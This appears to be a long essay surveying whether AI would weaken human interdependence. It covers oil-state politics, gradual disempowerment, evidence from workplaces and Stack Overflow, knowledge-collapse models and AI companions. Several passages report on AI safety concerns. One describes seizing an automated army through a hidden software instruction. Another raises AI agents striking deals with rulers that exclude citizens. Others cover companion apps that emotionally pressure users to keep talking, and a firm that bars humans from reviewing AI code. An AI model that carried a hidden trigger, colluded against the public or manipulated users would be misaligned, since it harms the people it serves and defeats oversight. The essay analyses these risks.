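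Thad Dunning argued in *Crude Democracy* (2008) that oil can help democracy. Voters who have oil money to spend have less reason to tax the rich, so the rich have less reason to fear democracy. AI probably wouldn't have this effect, because the rich would own it.

Oil states also differ widely in how they treat their people. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, a series of essays on AI, quote a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each had just over $8,000 a year in resource income per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same autocrat since the 1970s. Deaths in early childhood fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010 in Oman, but only from 263 to 109 in Equatorial Guinea.

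Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the danger of revolt, and Oman's sultan came to power during a left-wing rebellion. He is like the elite in the second row of the table, which shares its money but keeps its power. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the use of AI, claims that most people in Oman live in abject poverty. The figures on child deaths make that hard to believe, but they are consistent with the theory, since Omanis got their clinics from a ruler who had reason to fear them.

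Norway is the usual example of a country that had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per person. *The Intelligence Curse* also cites a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic did not.

That is encouraging, but the Norwegian state still needs its citizens. Oil provides about 30 per cent of the government's revenue, so most of the rest has to come from an economy in which people work. Norway shows that a democracy can share a windfall fairly, but it can't show what would happen in a democracy whose citizens had nothing else to live on.

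Alaska comes slightly closer. It has no state income tax, and oil paid for most of its government for decades. Since 1982 it has given nearly every resident a yearly dividend from an oil fund. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's supreme court ruled that he could. Alaskans then elected a governor who promised to restore it, and they have argued ever since about whether the money should go to dividends or to services such as schools. Alaskans kept the vote throughout, but most adults there also have jobs, and the federal government doesn't depend on Alaska's oil.

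### How AI could remove the need for citizens

Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil. In their account, governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money or could remove them from power. Once AI earns the money, a school no longer pays for itself, so the government stops funding it. People who can't earn a living lose the means to demand anything. Parents might still strongly prefer a human chemistry teacher, but nobody with money would have a reason to employ her. Oil's owners have a reason to develop other industries because oil eventually runs out, but AI's owners would not have that reason.

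They add that a country competing with others might fall behind if it taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income. This depends on how much the income costs relative to the economy. A basic income equal to half of today's average income would take half of today's output but only 5 per cent of an economy ten times as large. A country could spend that 5 per cent and still grow nearly as fast as its rivals, unless voters wanted their basic incomes to keep pace with the economy.

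*The Intelligence Curse* acknowledges that cultures and institutions change slowly, so its argument is about where incentives would push governments in the long run. It doesn't show how strong that push would be or how soon it would come.

The Oxford economist Jean-Paul Carvalho describes a more extreme sequence in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025).

1. AI and robots replace workers, so the elite no longer needs a healthy or educated population.
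2. Strikes stop disrupting production. Surveillance makes revolt harder, and personalised virtual worlds make people less interested in it.
3. Rich families leave the market. One that owns a car factory converts it to make robots, which then grow the family's food and clean its house.
4. The government can't tax sales and wages that no longer exist, so it runs out of money just as more people need help.
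5. The elite loses contact with everyone else and stops caring what happens to them.

Carvalho points out that even a feudal lord needed a steward, a butcher and a blacksmith, and had obligations to them. At the end of the sequence Carvalho describes, the elite might let most people die. He calls this a tail risk, meaning a very bad outcome that may be unlikely. His proposals to prevent it include stricter competition policy and choosing some legislators by lot.

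The evidence is strongest for surveillance. Carvalho cites research that found that local governments in China buy facial-recognition systems after unrest and that the systems reduce it. The third step is more doubtful, because a family with a robot factory would still need chips from other companies and someone to protect its land from other factory-owning families. A government could also tax the land, even if nobody sold what grew on it.

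Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe a process in which the government has plenty of money. They argue that people influence a state deliberately, by voting and protesting, and also because it can't run without them. AI could weaken both kinds of influence. As AI produced more of the country's income, the government would rely on taxing AI profits and have less reason to educate people or keep them content. AI would also write and interpret more of the laws, until citizens could hardly understand them.

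Machines would replace police and soldiers too. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. A ruler with obedient machines wouldn't face such refusals.

No government would have to plan any of this. Each would adopt AI because its rivals did, and because AI officials were cheaper and more consistent than human ones and didn't take bribes or build followings. Crime might fall and services improve. Elections would continue, but politicians would ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them. Companies that gained from automation would spend some of their profits on influencing politics and culture, which would make the process harder to stop.

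*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that nothing interrupts progress in AI. An interruption would give people time to prepare, though it wouldn't change a government's incentives once superhuman AI existed. A bigger gap in the argument is that it doesn't explain why a government would want to take away people's rights. Kulveit and colleagues show that a government would lose less by doing so, but a rich government may also lose little by leaving those rights in place.

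David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of Kulveit's co-authors, suggested in an August 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin that governments might restrict protest just to keep functioning. If 30 or 40 per cent of people had no jobs, he said, they would have time to block roads all day, and they could improve their position only by demanding a larger share of what AI produced. Governments also wouldn't need to let people move around freely to get to work. Wiblin noted the tension in saying that people would lose power because they had become such effective activists. Duvenaud accepted the description and said their effectiveness would provoke the crackdown.

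According to the interview's summary, Duvenaud sees liberal democracy as a historical "aberration" that arose because states needed educated and free citizens to compete. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he told Wiblin. Democracy with votes for all adults is recent, but so is mass literacy, and few people expect that to disappear. The early councils that Stasavage describes also suggest that shared power is less unusual than Duvenaud implies, but they support his explanation because they were most common where rulers couldn't manage without their subjects.

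Duvenaud compared people in the future to English aristocrats, who owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the wealth of the Industrial Revolution. Many of their descendants still live very comfortably, and so does the king, though the government could run without him, so the law can protect a group that is no longer useful. Duvenaud admitted that people might keep a small share of the wealth forever, but thought they would be very vulnerable.

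### The case for liberalism

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib give the fullest reply in *Liberalism Forever* (August 2026). They argue that markets and democracy would still be the best institutions in a world with very advanced AI, and that people who expect disaster underestimate how well these institutions adapt. They note that Marx saw real problems in early industrial society but didn't foresee the welfare state.

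Their argument for markets begins with *tacit* information, which people have but can't easily put into words. The teacher may not know whether she would rather have a bigger kitchen or a shorter commute until she sees two flats at two prices. AI could process information far better than Soviet planners did, but it would still have to get the information out of people. A stronger view, which they take from the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that her choice creates the preference, so there is nothing for AI to get out of her beforehand.

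Goldstein and Salib also expect specialisation to keep trade worthwhile. One civilisation might get better at propulsion and another at turning matter into computers. Both would gain by exchanging what they made or learned, even if one was far more advanced.

Their account of democracy relies on *selectorate theory*, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues presented in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every ruler needs a winning coalition, a group whose support is enough to keep him in power. Suppose a ruler has 1,000 to spend in a country of 1,000 people. He can spend it on presents for his supporters or on cleaning the air, which is worth 5 to each person. If he needs only ten supporters, he can give each a present worth 100, which they will prefer to clean air. If he needs 501, each present is worth about 2, and they will prefer clean air. Democracies have large winning coalitions,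 so their leaders provide more public goods.

Goldstein and Salib also value democracy because it corrects errors. Voters don't have to know which policy is best. If they can tell that things are going badly, they can remove the government without bloodshed. This would matter more if medicine let dictators live for centuries. Elections and rights also help groups with different values compromise. Goldstein and Salib concede that democracy would lose one advantage, since a government with superhuman AI would have less to learn from pooling voters' opinions.

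They think it is hard to tell whether the threat of revolt would shrink. Weapons might become so cheap and destructive that governments would have more to fear from citizens than they do now. If AI agents guarded the government, those agents might have interests of their own, and poor agents might want taxation and redistribution as much as poor people do.

They reply to Kulveit and colleagues that if AI put most people out of work, most voters would want redistribution so that they didn't starve, and the money they received would make them the economy's main customers. They also deny that such a country would be a rentier state. In the original theory, the rent comes from abroad and only a few people help to collect it. A government that taxed AI would depend on citizens who owned the AI and could refuse to pay or threaten to stop production. Even if one company owned all the AI, voters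 could easily elect a government that took the company over or taxed it heavily.

### What keeps the coalition large?

Several of these arguments explain why people would want markets and democracy, but not why they would get to keep them. A ruler needs to know what kind of flat the teacher wants only if he hopes to please her, and if she has no money, the market won't reveal her preference anyway. Error correction helps citizens, but a ruler may not want it if correcting an error would mean removing him from power. The two specialised civilisations could trade profitably with each other without either employing any humans.

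The winning-coalition argument has the most serious problem, because it assumes the coalition will stay the same size. If machines did the ruler's policing, he could perhaps ignore all but ten of his 501 supporters, and those ten would prefer private gifts to public goods such as clean air. According to selectorate theory itself, rulers prefer to depend on fewer people. The theory therefore explains what governments do with a wide franchise but gives no reason to think the franchise would survive. Similarly, the claim that voters would demand redistribution is true only while their votes decide who governs.

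A leader might also keep a large coalition but make it easier to satisfy. *Polarization by Design* (2025) models an elite that needs majority approval and uses AI to change what people want. In the model, a single elite divides the public faster as persuasion gets easier, though competition between two elites can reverse this effect. If elites shaped people's preferences this way, people would still vote, but their votes would protect them less.

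Goldstein and Salib argue that taking away the right to vote requires either a coup or very broad consent. History partly supports them. Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi (1997) found that no democracy had fallen in a country richer than Argentina was in 1975. But Hungary and Turkey have since become much less democratic without a successful coup, and Louisiana's politicians took the vote from most Black men even though the US Constitution forbade it. Constitutions work when enough people with power enforce them. The rich democracies in the study all needed their citizens' work, so their survival doesn't show that wealth alone would have been enough to protect them.

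Coups may get easier as well. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that someone could seize an automated army through a hidden instruction in its software, without winning over thousands of soldiers. *AI Behavioral Science* (2025) mentions a model in which more automation makes repression more worthwhile, and vice versa.

Cheap weapons are an unreliable substitute for strikes because a threat wins concessions only if conceding ends it. In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, the majority stops threatening revolution once it has the vote. But suppose one person in ten million would release a plague however well the government treated everyone. A country of 70 million would have seven such people, and its government would have more reason to watch the whole population than to share money with it. AI agents with their own interests might not help citizens either, since they could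 make a deal with the ruler that excluded people.

Goldstein and Salib are partly right about the comparison with oil. Andersen and Ross's reply suggests that a government that owns its source of income is more dangerous than one that has to tax private owners. But the other part of the theory, that collecting the rent takes few people, could fit AI even better than oil. If a handful of companies could threaten to stop production, the government would have to listen to them, but not necessarily to the teacher.

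Wider ownership would help her, though shares are weaker protection than skills. Nobody can get a chemistry lesson from her without her cooperation, but a government could take her shares by changing an entry in a register. She also couldn't shut down a data centre in protest if she owned only a hundred-millionth of it. She would need millions of other shareholders to act with her and a court to take their side.

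Goldstein and Salib's view has its best chance if people act before AI can replace them. People in democracies still have both votes and work that others need, so they could demand safeguards now. They could require, for example, that machines in the police and army refuse unlawful orders, and that no single official can rewrite the machines' instructions. Such machines might defend a constitution more reliably than people do, since nobody could frighten or bribe them. Norway similarly had its institutions ready before the oil arrived. The safeguards would work only if they lasted after the people who demanded them had lost their bargaining power.

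### What it would mean for autonomy

If the pessimists are right, the teacher might be destitute, or she might have a pleasant flat and excellent medical care. In the second case she could still choose her books, friends and hobbies. But she would keep these freedoms only as long as they didn't inconvenience anyone powerful, and she could do nothing if the government closed her choir or told her where to live. On Marina Oshana's view of autonomy, the possibility of such interference would alone make her unfree. On causal theories, she could be autonomous in private life until somebody interfered.

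If Goldstein and Salib are right, a citizen would keep her political rights and private freedom but depend on other voters for her money, like Srnicek and Williams's worker on a basic income. She would need allies, perhaps more than she does now, because she couldn't make up for a lost election by working harder.

Those voters would also be her rivals. Duvenaud compared people living on a fixed basic income to baby birds cheeping for food, where whatever one gets is lost to the others. He admitted they could all gain by persuading the government to increase the total. He worried more that a government that handed out everyone's income would have to decide whose way of life deserved it. A town might pay parents more than hermits, or singers more than people who played computer games all day. An equal, unconditional payment would avoid most of those judgements and leave people freer to live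 as they liked.

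## Do people with AI still ask each other? Evidence from work and shared knowledge, 2023 to 2026

Nobody has built superhuman AI yet, but since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 many people have had an assistant that answers questions they would once have taken to a colleague. Researchers have begun to measure whether those people ask each other less. Most of the evidence comes from offices and software companies, where people rely on each other's knowledge and judgement every day and their tools often record it.

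### Who knows what

The American psychologist Daniel Wegner argued in the 1980s that couples and teams remember things jointly, which he called *transactive memory*. Each member carries a mental directory of who knows what. As *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) explains, members have to learn what the others are good at, keep track of it, and go to the right person when they need something. A chemistry teacher, for example, doesn't know the new exam rules, but she knows that her colleague does. That colleague reads the exam board's circulars because she expects people to ask. The directory therefore affects what people learn as well as whom they ask.

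In an experiment Wegner and two co-authors published in 1991, members of 59 dating couples memorised information alongside either their partner or a stranger. When nobody assigned them topics, couples remembered more than pairs of strangers, presumably because each partner left some topics to the other. When the experimenters told each person which topics to remember, couples remembered less than strangers. So an outside system for dividing up knowledge can help strangers but hinder people who know each other.

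If one AI can answer everyone's questions, the directory of who knows what needs only one entry. The teacher no longer has to know who understands exam rules, but her colleague no longer has a reason to read the circulars. If the AI is wrong, it may also mislead the whole school at once. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) use a mathematical model to reach a related result. They find that when one global system replaces several local ones that each specialise in a place or topic, people learn less well about at least one of the things they need to know.

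AI can also join a team's directory of who knows what without replacing it. *When Does GenAI Use Support Critical Thinking?* (2026) describes a study of intensive-care teams that had an AI diagnostic agent. Teams that drew on the AI thought of more new hypotheses and spoke up more often, but only if they were already performing well.

### One person with AI against two without

The best experiment on whether AI can stand in for a colleague took place at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble between May and July 2024. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Dell'Acqua, Ayoubi and colleagues (2025) had employees spend a day developing ideas for real problems in their own business units. The published version covers 791 people, randomly assigned to work alone or in pairs, with or without a tool built on GPT-4. Each pair had one person from research and one from the commercial side, as in the company's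 own teams. Expert judges scored the proposals without knowing who had used AI.

| Who worked on the proposal | Average quality, compared with one person without AI | Chance of a proposal in the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 0 | 5.8% |
| Two people | +0.24 standard deviations | 9.5% |
| One person with AI | +0.37 | 7.7% |
| Two people with AI | +0.39 | 15.0% |

By the measure in the opening section, working with a partner improved proposals by 0.24 standard deviations for people without AI, but by only 0.02 for people with it. An improvement of 0.24 would move an average proposal ahead of about 59 per cent of those by people working alone.

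Pairs with AI look better in the last column, but they also used twice as many people. If two people with AI had worked separately, the chance that at least one of them would produce a top proposal would also have been about 15 per cent. The company would gain almost nothing by pairing them, provided somebody could tell which proposal was better.

People without AI seemed better at that kind of choice. Everyone wrote five ideas and picked one to develop. Pairs without AI picked their best idea about half the time, compared with about 37 per cent for people with AI. Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest that AI tends to approve of whatever people show it, while a human partner objects. But they add that people may not have used the AI for choosing, so the result doesn't show that AI chooses badly. The people with AI still ended up with better ideas, because they had better ones to choose from.

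AI also helped people working alone combine technical and commercial thinking, which was the purpose of the mixed pairs. Researchers working alone without AI tended to propose technical ideas, and commercial staff proposed commercial ones, but this difference disappeared among those who used AI. People working alone with AI also reported a larger rise in enthusiasm and energy during the task than pairs without it.

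The experiment probably understates the value of a familiar colleague. The pairs met online for one day, so they had little time to learn what each other knew. The groups with AI also had an hour's training in using it, which may account for some of their advantage. But GPT-4 was much weaker than the systems of 2026, so the value of a partner could easily have fallen further since.

### Questions that no longer reach colleagues

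Anthropic (2025), which makes the AI model Claude, surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them to study the effects of using Claude over months of ordinary work. Many now took questions to Claude first. One said that 80 to 90 per cent of their questions went to Claude. Another said that Claude had reduced their dependence on their team by 80 per cent, but that the last 20 per cent was "crucial".

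Such percentages can mislead, because the first of these employees also asked far more questions than before. Someone who used to ask colleagues ten questions a week and now asks sixty, 85 per cent of them to Claude, still asks colleagues nine. About half of the interviewees said they worked with their colleagues much as before.

Others had noticed that colleagues turned to each other less. A senior engineer was sad that junior staff came with questions less often, but thought the juniors got better answers and learned faster. Another employee liked working with people and found it "sad that I 'need' them less now".

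The employees didn't answer anonymously, their employer sells the product, and people with strong views were probably more likely to take part. As early adopters, they were also likely to change first, so the study is better evidence that such changes can happen than that they are common.

By June 2026 Anthropic had introduced hackathons and pair-programming lunches to bring employees back together. An engineering head there told Fortune (2026) that working on Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had started to feel lonely because everyone spent so much time with their own AI agents. She said she learned something every time she watched someone else work. People can evidently keep up a practice on purpose after its old function has weakened, at least when their employer organizes it.

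*AI-Induced Social Erosion* (Chow, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a more recent experiment on whether AI causes people to ask each other for help less. In it, 248 knowledge workers read short descriptions of work tasks, which varied in whether and how the worker used AI, and said how likely they would be to ask colleagues for help afterwards. Across 2,444 judgements, they said they would be less likely to ask after doing a task with AI, especially after brainstorming. The drop was smaller when the AI was used in a shared workspace where colleagues could see it. Managers' relationships with colleagues were less vulnerable than those of non-managers.

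Because the researchers controlled the descriptions, they could isolate the effect of AI on what people said they would do. But someone who says she wouldn't ask a colleague about a problem might still mention it when they meet at the coffee machine.

People have good reasons to ask a machine rather than a colleague, since asking a colleague takes up her time, reveals what they don't know and leaves them owing her a small favor. Chow and colleagues cite research which found that people feel less indebted and more autonomous when they get help from AI, and then seek more of it. But owing each other small favors is also part of how colleagues come to trust each other. In another study that Chow and colleagues cite, however, people who often used AI at work felt a stronger need for company and helped their colleagues more, though they were also lonelier and slept worse.

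This evidence supports the early part of Dan Williams's argument, in which the teacher and her colleague each save ten minutes by asking an AI about the exam rules. It doesn't yet show that they would treat each other worse.

### Who checks the work

People may ask each other fewer questions but still depend on each other to catch mistakes. Programmers usually submit a change to shared code as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before anyone adds it to the product. Reviewers find errors and learn what the rest of the team is doing.

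*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told them to use AI to double their completed pull requests within a year. Ten months later they were close to that target. The researchers compared each developer before and after adopting AI and estimated an immediate gain of about 12 per cent, which grew as developers used the tools more. By April 2026 the company labelled about 90 per cent of pull requests as AI-authored.

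The number of requests per reviewer roughly doubled. Within months, automated reviewers covered more of the code than people did. Human reviewers increasingly approved changes without commenting, so an approval in the company's records meant less than it used to.

The developers didn't have to undo or fix changes afterwards any more often than before. Perhaps the automated reviewers were doing a good job, or perhaps much of the human review had never caught many problems. Some problems may also take longer than a few months to appear. This was one company that gave its staff unlimited access to AI, so other firms may change more slowly.

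Programmers disagree about the role people should have in code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) describes one camp that considers human review the bottleneck and another that wants people to stay accountable at every step. The company StrongDM instructs its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some of its critics answer that people must keep control over what code is added to the product.

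### The fall of Stack Overflow

Programmers also used to help strangers on the website Stack Overflow, where anyone could ask a question and volunteers answered it. The answers stayed there for everyone else with the same problem, whereas an answer from a chatbot usually helps only the person who asked.

Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues (2024) estimated that activity on Stack Overflow fell by about 25 per cent within six months of ChatGPT's release. They compared it with similar sites in Russia and China, where people had less access to ChatGPT, and with mathematics forums, where ChatGPT was less useful at the time. The votes that posts received hardly changed, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have replaced only low-quality questions.

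The later fall was far larger. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, reports the site's own counts.

| Period | New questions |
|---|---|
| 2016, the highest year | 2,183,926 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 |
| 2023 | 788,512 |
| 2024 | 398,648 |
| 2025 | 108,981 |
| January to July 2026 | 12,322 |

In July 2026 people asked 1,442 questions, compared with 207,204 in March 2014. The July count was slightly higher than June's, but one month's increase isn't enough to show that the decline has ended. The counts leave out deleted questions and don't measure how many people still read the old answers.

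AI can't be the whole explanation. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* dates the start of a faster decline to June 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, and contrasts ChatGPT's politeness with the manner of the site's moderators. Poleg's *Questions Humans Still Ask* adds that many moderators went on strike in 2023 and that the site changed its rules on AI content. Still, annual questions fell by 39 per cent in the six years to 2022 and by 92 per cent in the next three. Old complaints about rude moderators can't easily explain that acceleration, and the comparison with Russian and Chinese sites is good evidence that ChatGPT caused part of it.

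Programmers who use chatbots still benefit from what other programmers know, because the chatbots were trained partly on Stack Overflow's archive. But programmers have mostly stopped adding to it. How much this matters depends on whether they still learn new things and share them elsewhere.

### How good answers could use up shared knowledge

In the working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, which has not been peer reviewed, Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) modelled how such a decline could reinforce itself. In their model, a good decision needs both *general knowledge*, such as how a disease works, and *context-specific knowledge*, such as a particular patient's symptoms.

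1. When someone makes an effort to learn about her own case, she also adds a little to the general knowledge that everyone shares.
2. Her own addition is too small to affect her, so she ignores it when deciding how much effort to make.
3. AI gives her good advice about her own case, so she makes less effort. This is sensible, and she is better off at first.
4. Everyone else does the same, so people add less to general knowledge. The world keeps changing, so the old knowledge goes out of date.
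5. With less general knowledge, learning about one's own case becomes less useful, and people make even less effort.

The model measures the stock of general knowledge by its precision, *X*, which is higher when people's best guess is closer to the truth. If people add *c* in one period and the world changes by an amount *s*, the next period's stock is *X*′:

1 ÷ *X*′ = 1 ÷ (*X* + *c*) + *s*

Suppose *s* is 0.1. A stock of 5 stays at 5 if people add 5 each period, because 1/10 + 0.1 = 1/5. If they add only 1, it falls to 3.75 in the next period and eventually settles at 2.7. In the table below, the contributions and the chances of being right about one's own case are made up, and the other figures follow from the model's equations.

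| | People add | Stock settles at | Right about the general facts | Right about one's own case | Right about both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5 | 5 | 97% | 70% | 68% |
| Good AI | 1 | 2.7 | 90% | 95% | 85% |
| Nearly perfect AI | 0.1 | 0.95 | 67% | 99% | 66% |

The good AI helps people a lot, even though they know less in general. The nearly perfect AI has little room left to improve on individual cases, and it discourages so much learning that people make slightly worse decisions than they would with no AI, though they save the effort of learning. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, long-run welfare falls once the AI is accurate enough.

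In the model, general knowledge disappears altogether if people's effort responds strongly enough to the reward for learning. The critical elasticity is 4, at which a 10 per cent cut in the reward reduces effort by about a third. When general knowledge is already scarce and its stock halves, the effort needed to maintain it falls to a quarter. People's actual effort also falls to a quarter if the elasticity is 4, but it falls to an eighth if the elasticity is 6, which is too little to stop the stock from shrinking further. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI reduces the stock without starting this spiral, though the stock still approaches zero as AI advice approaches perfection.

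Two remedies follow from the model: improving how people pool what they learn, which always helps, and deliberately making AI less accurate. The MIT Stone Center, which published the paper, summarises a policy of suspending AI agents until public knowledge recovers, then permanently capping their accuracy. Such a policy seems hard to defend politically, because a government would have to tell patients that it had made their medical advice worse for the sake of future patients.

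### What the collapse depends on

*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) points out, in a critique of the model, that nobody has measured the elasticity. Stack Overflow shows that people will quickly stop asking in public, but a programmer might learn just as much from a private conversation with an AI. Some of Anthropic's engineers said they were learning faster, while others missed hunting for a bug and reading documents that didn't solve it but taught them how the system worked. This incidental learning is the by-product in the model's first step, and at least some people are producing less of it.

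The model also assumes that nobody contributes for pleasure. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that it leaves out overlapping generations and differences in what people want. If a few retired engineers answered questions because they enjoyed it, general knowledge could shrink but never vanish. Even a contribution of 0.1 in the table above keeps the stock at 0.95. Stack Overflow relied on people who enjoyed answering, but they can only help if others keep posting questions.

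The most important assumption is that AI doesn't discover general knowledge itself. Acemoglu and colleagues relax it by letting AI produce some new knowledge. If that knowledge can't fully replace what people learn, the same forces operate, but some general knowledge always remains. But superhuman AI would by definition outperform the best researchers at nearly all of the work of discovering general knowledge. It might need laboratories and experiments, but it would hardly need programmers' write-ups of the bugs they encounter.

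So the model fits the next few years better than a world with superhuman AI. In that world, medical knowledge might keep growing while fewer people understood it. Patients would still get excellent treatment, but they would depend on whoever supplied it, like the people Yuval Noah Harari compares to cows.

### Which needs would last

For now, people do much of the work of directing and checking AI. More than half of the employees in Anthropic's survey said they could fully delegate at most a fifth of their work. They mostly kept strategy and design for themselves, along with decisions that required taste or knowledge of the organisation. But the share of Claude Code sessions that involved design or planning rose from 1 to 10 per cent between February and August 2025.

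Much of this work exists because current AI makes mistakes or lacks information. One engineer did some tasks without Claude because explaining the team's code to it took too long. An AI with access to every message and meeting wouldn't need the explanation. People would also no longer need to review code for errors, since a superhuman AI would find more of them. People who didn't trust an AI might still want a second opinion, but another company's AI could probably give a better one than a colleague could.

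Some knowledge begins with particular people. The teacher's brother noticed that their father had trouble seeing, and this wasn't recorded anywhere until he mentioned it. Their father is the best person to ask whether giving up his car frightens him. Cameras and sensors could detect some of what relatives notice, but an AI would still often have to ask people what they felt and wanted. It could then pass on the answers, so the teacher might depend on what her father said without talking to him.

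Setting priorities requires both information and authority. Even an AI that correctly predicted what the teachers at a school wanted would need their permission to decide for them, as with the votes in Glen Weyl's political examples. Better AI wouldn't remove this need, but it exists only where people have to decide something together and have the power to do so.

Vouching for a claim also has two parts. When a doctor signs a prescription, she gives the patient evidence that the drug is suitable, and she accepts that she could lose her licence if she has been careless. A superhuman AI could supply better evidence, but losing a licence wouldn't matter to it unless it had interests of its own, so people may still want a person who can be held responsible. That person needn't be the patient's own doctor, since a company could pay compensation and an insurer could inspect its systems.

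Fewer people are also needed to answer for work than to do it. One Anthropic employee imagined being responsible for the output of "1, 5, or 100 Claudes". If one person answers for a hundred agents, society still needs that person, but it may not need the other ninety-nine who used to do the work. And if she approves everything without reading it, she will take the blame for decisions she didn't really make. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact of a crash.

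To avoid that, the person in charge has to know enough to refuse. Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision", in which people need coding skills to supervise Claude but may lose them by using it. Some of its engineers occasionally do a task without Claude to stay in practice. Today's junior staff will be the ones supervising AI in twenty years, and they have fewer chances to learn from senior colleagues if they take their questions to Claude. An employer could pay senior staff to teach them anyway, but it has little reason to once it believes human supervisors no longer catch anything the AI misses.

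## Personal relationships and AI companions, 2023 to 2026

People could stop asking colleagues for help, and even stop trading with strangers, but still need their friends, partners and families. In the opening section's example, the chemistry teacher gets 100 points from her oldest friend, and only he can provide 40 of them. If most people have needs like that, interdependence would shrink without disappearing. But AI might gradually erase those needs or keep people from forming them.

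### Needing help, wanting someone and being needed

Suppose the teacher has a terrible week and phones her friend. She wants to know whether the head teacher treated her unfairly, which any sensible person could tell her. She also wants to talk to this friend in particular, because he remembers what she was like in her first job. And she likes that he phones her when he has a bad week, because it means he needs her too.

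AI could give the teacher the kind of advice her friend gives her, but it would have more trouble taking his place. The American philosopher Robert Nozick argued in *The Examined Life* (1989) that someone who loves another person doesn't want to "trade up", even to someone with more of the same good qualities. Niko Kolodny (2003) argued that this needn't be irrational, because people's reason for loving a friend is partly the relationship they have had. Neither an AI nor a kinder, funnier stranger would have been there when the teacher was nineteen, as her friend was.

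This argument applies better to existing friendships than to future ones. Many friendships begin because two people need something ordinary, such as a flatmate, a lift to work or someone to revise with, and the shared history comes later. If AI met these needs, people might keep the friends they had but make fewer new ones. A child could also build a shared history with an AI companion, and remember at forty that it was there when she was nineteen.

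Some adults already have attachments of this kind. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (De Freitas, 2026) reports that users of the companion app Replika felt closer to their AI than to anyone except a family member. They expected to mourn losing it more than losing any other technology, but less than losing a pet. When the company removed erotic role-play from the app, Replika users' posts expressed more grief than ChatGPT users' posts did after a major ChatGPT update. These users had chosen Replika and stayed with it, so they are hardly typical, but they show that loyalty to one particular companion can compete with human ties as well as protect them.

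Being needed is more fragile than being attached because it depends on the other person's alternatives. Suppose 15 of the friend's 40 points come from the teacher being useful to him. If his AI starts giving him better advice than she can, at any hour, those 15 points disappear. Her dependence on him falls from 40 to 25 even though nothing has replaced him, and buying her own AI can't restore the points. He might still want her company, and many people would settle for that. But a retired father whose children no longer ask him to fix anything may not feel that an invitation to lunch makes up for it.

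Some evidence suggests that helping others is good for people. Stephanie Brown and colleagues (2003) followed 423 older married couples for five years and found that people who gave more help were less likely to die during that time, while receiving help was not linked to a lower risk. They adjusted for differences in health, but people who help others may be healthier in ways the study did not measure.

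AI companions can also act as if they need their users. De Freitas, a psychologist at Harvard Business School, argues that this appeals to people's urge to look after others, as well as their wish for comfort. He cites an audit of five major companion platforms, all of which put emotional pressure on users who tried to end a conversation. One message read, "I exist solely for you, remember?" Such tactics kept people talking longer. De Freitas suspects that some users neglect other people because they are caring for the AI instead, a prediction he offers for researchers to test.

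As long as AI has no needs of its own, these users only seem to be needed. Some may not mind, but others would feel deceived, as they might if a lonely pen friend they had cheered up for years turned out to have been invented by a company's marketing department.

### What AI companions do for loneliness

Loneliness is a separate question from time spent with people, since people can feel lonely in company and contented alone. There is fairly good evidence that AI companions relieve loneliness in the short term. In an April 2023 experiment reported in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues randomly assigned people to spend 15 minutes in different ways and had them rate their loneliness before and afterwards on a 100-point scale.

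| What people did for 15 minutes | Loneliness before | Loneliness after |
|---|---|---|
| Talked to a chatbot | 33.5 | 26.8 |
| Talked to a chatbot they believed was human | 42.7 | 32.8 |
| Talked to another person | 38.4 | 31.3 |
| Watched YouTube | 31.9 | 28.8 |
| Did nothing | 41.2 | 46.1 |

The chatbot, which ran on a version of GPT-3, helped about as much as the person. But that person was a stranger from the same online pool of paid participants, so the result doesn't show that AI can match a friend. The groups were also small, with 54 people talking to the chatbot and 46 to a person. The biggest drop came among those who wrongly believed they were talking to a human. This finding should be treated cautiously, because only 37 per cent of the people in that group believed this, and the researchers left out the rest.

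In a second experiment, 314 people talked to a GPT-4 companion every day for a week, while 362 others only reported how lonely they felt. A conversation reduced loneliness by about 6 points on average. The drop was largest on the first day and stayed about the same size after that, which means most of the loneliness came back between conversations.

De Freitas and colleagues also tested why the conversations worked. They gave 1,381 people one of three chatbots, all built on the same model. A warm companion reduced loneliness by 8.7 points and a businesslike assistant by 2.1, while a third that would only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion made no difference. People felt far more "heard" by the companion, and this explained most of its advantage. It therefore seems that people could get the experience of being listened to from something other than a friend.

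People may still be better than chatbots at relieving loneliness. De Freitas describes a later study by Ruo-Ning Li and colleagues in which texting every day with a randomly chosen peer reduced loneliness more than texting with a chatbot. The peers had met briefly in person beforehand, which may have helped.

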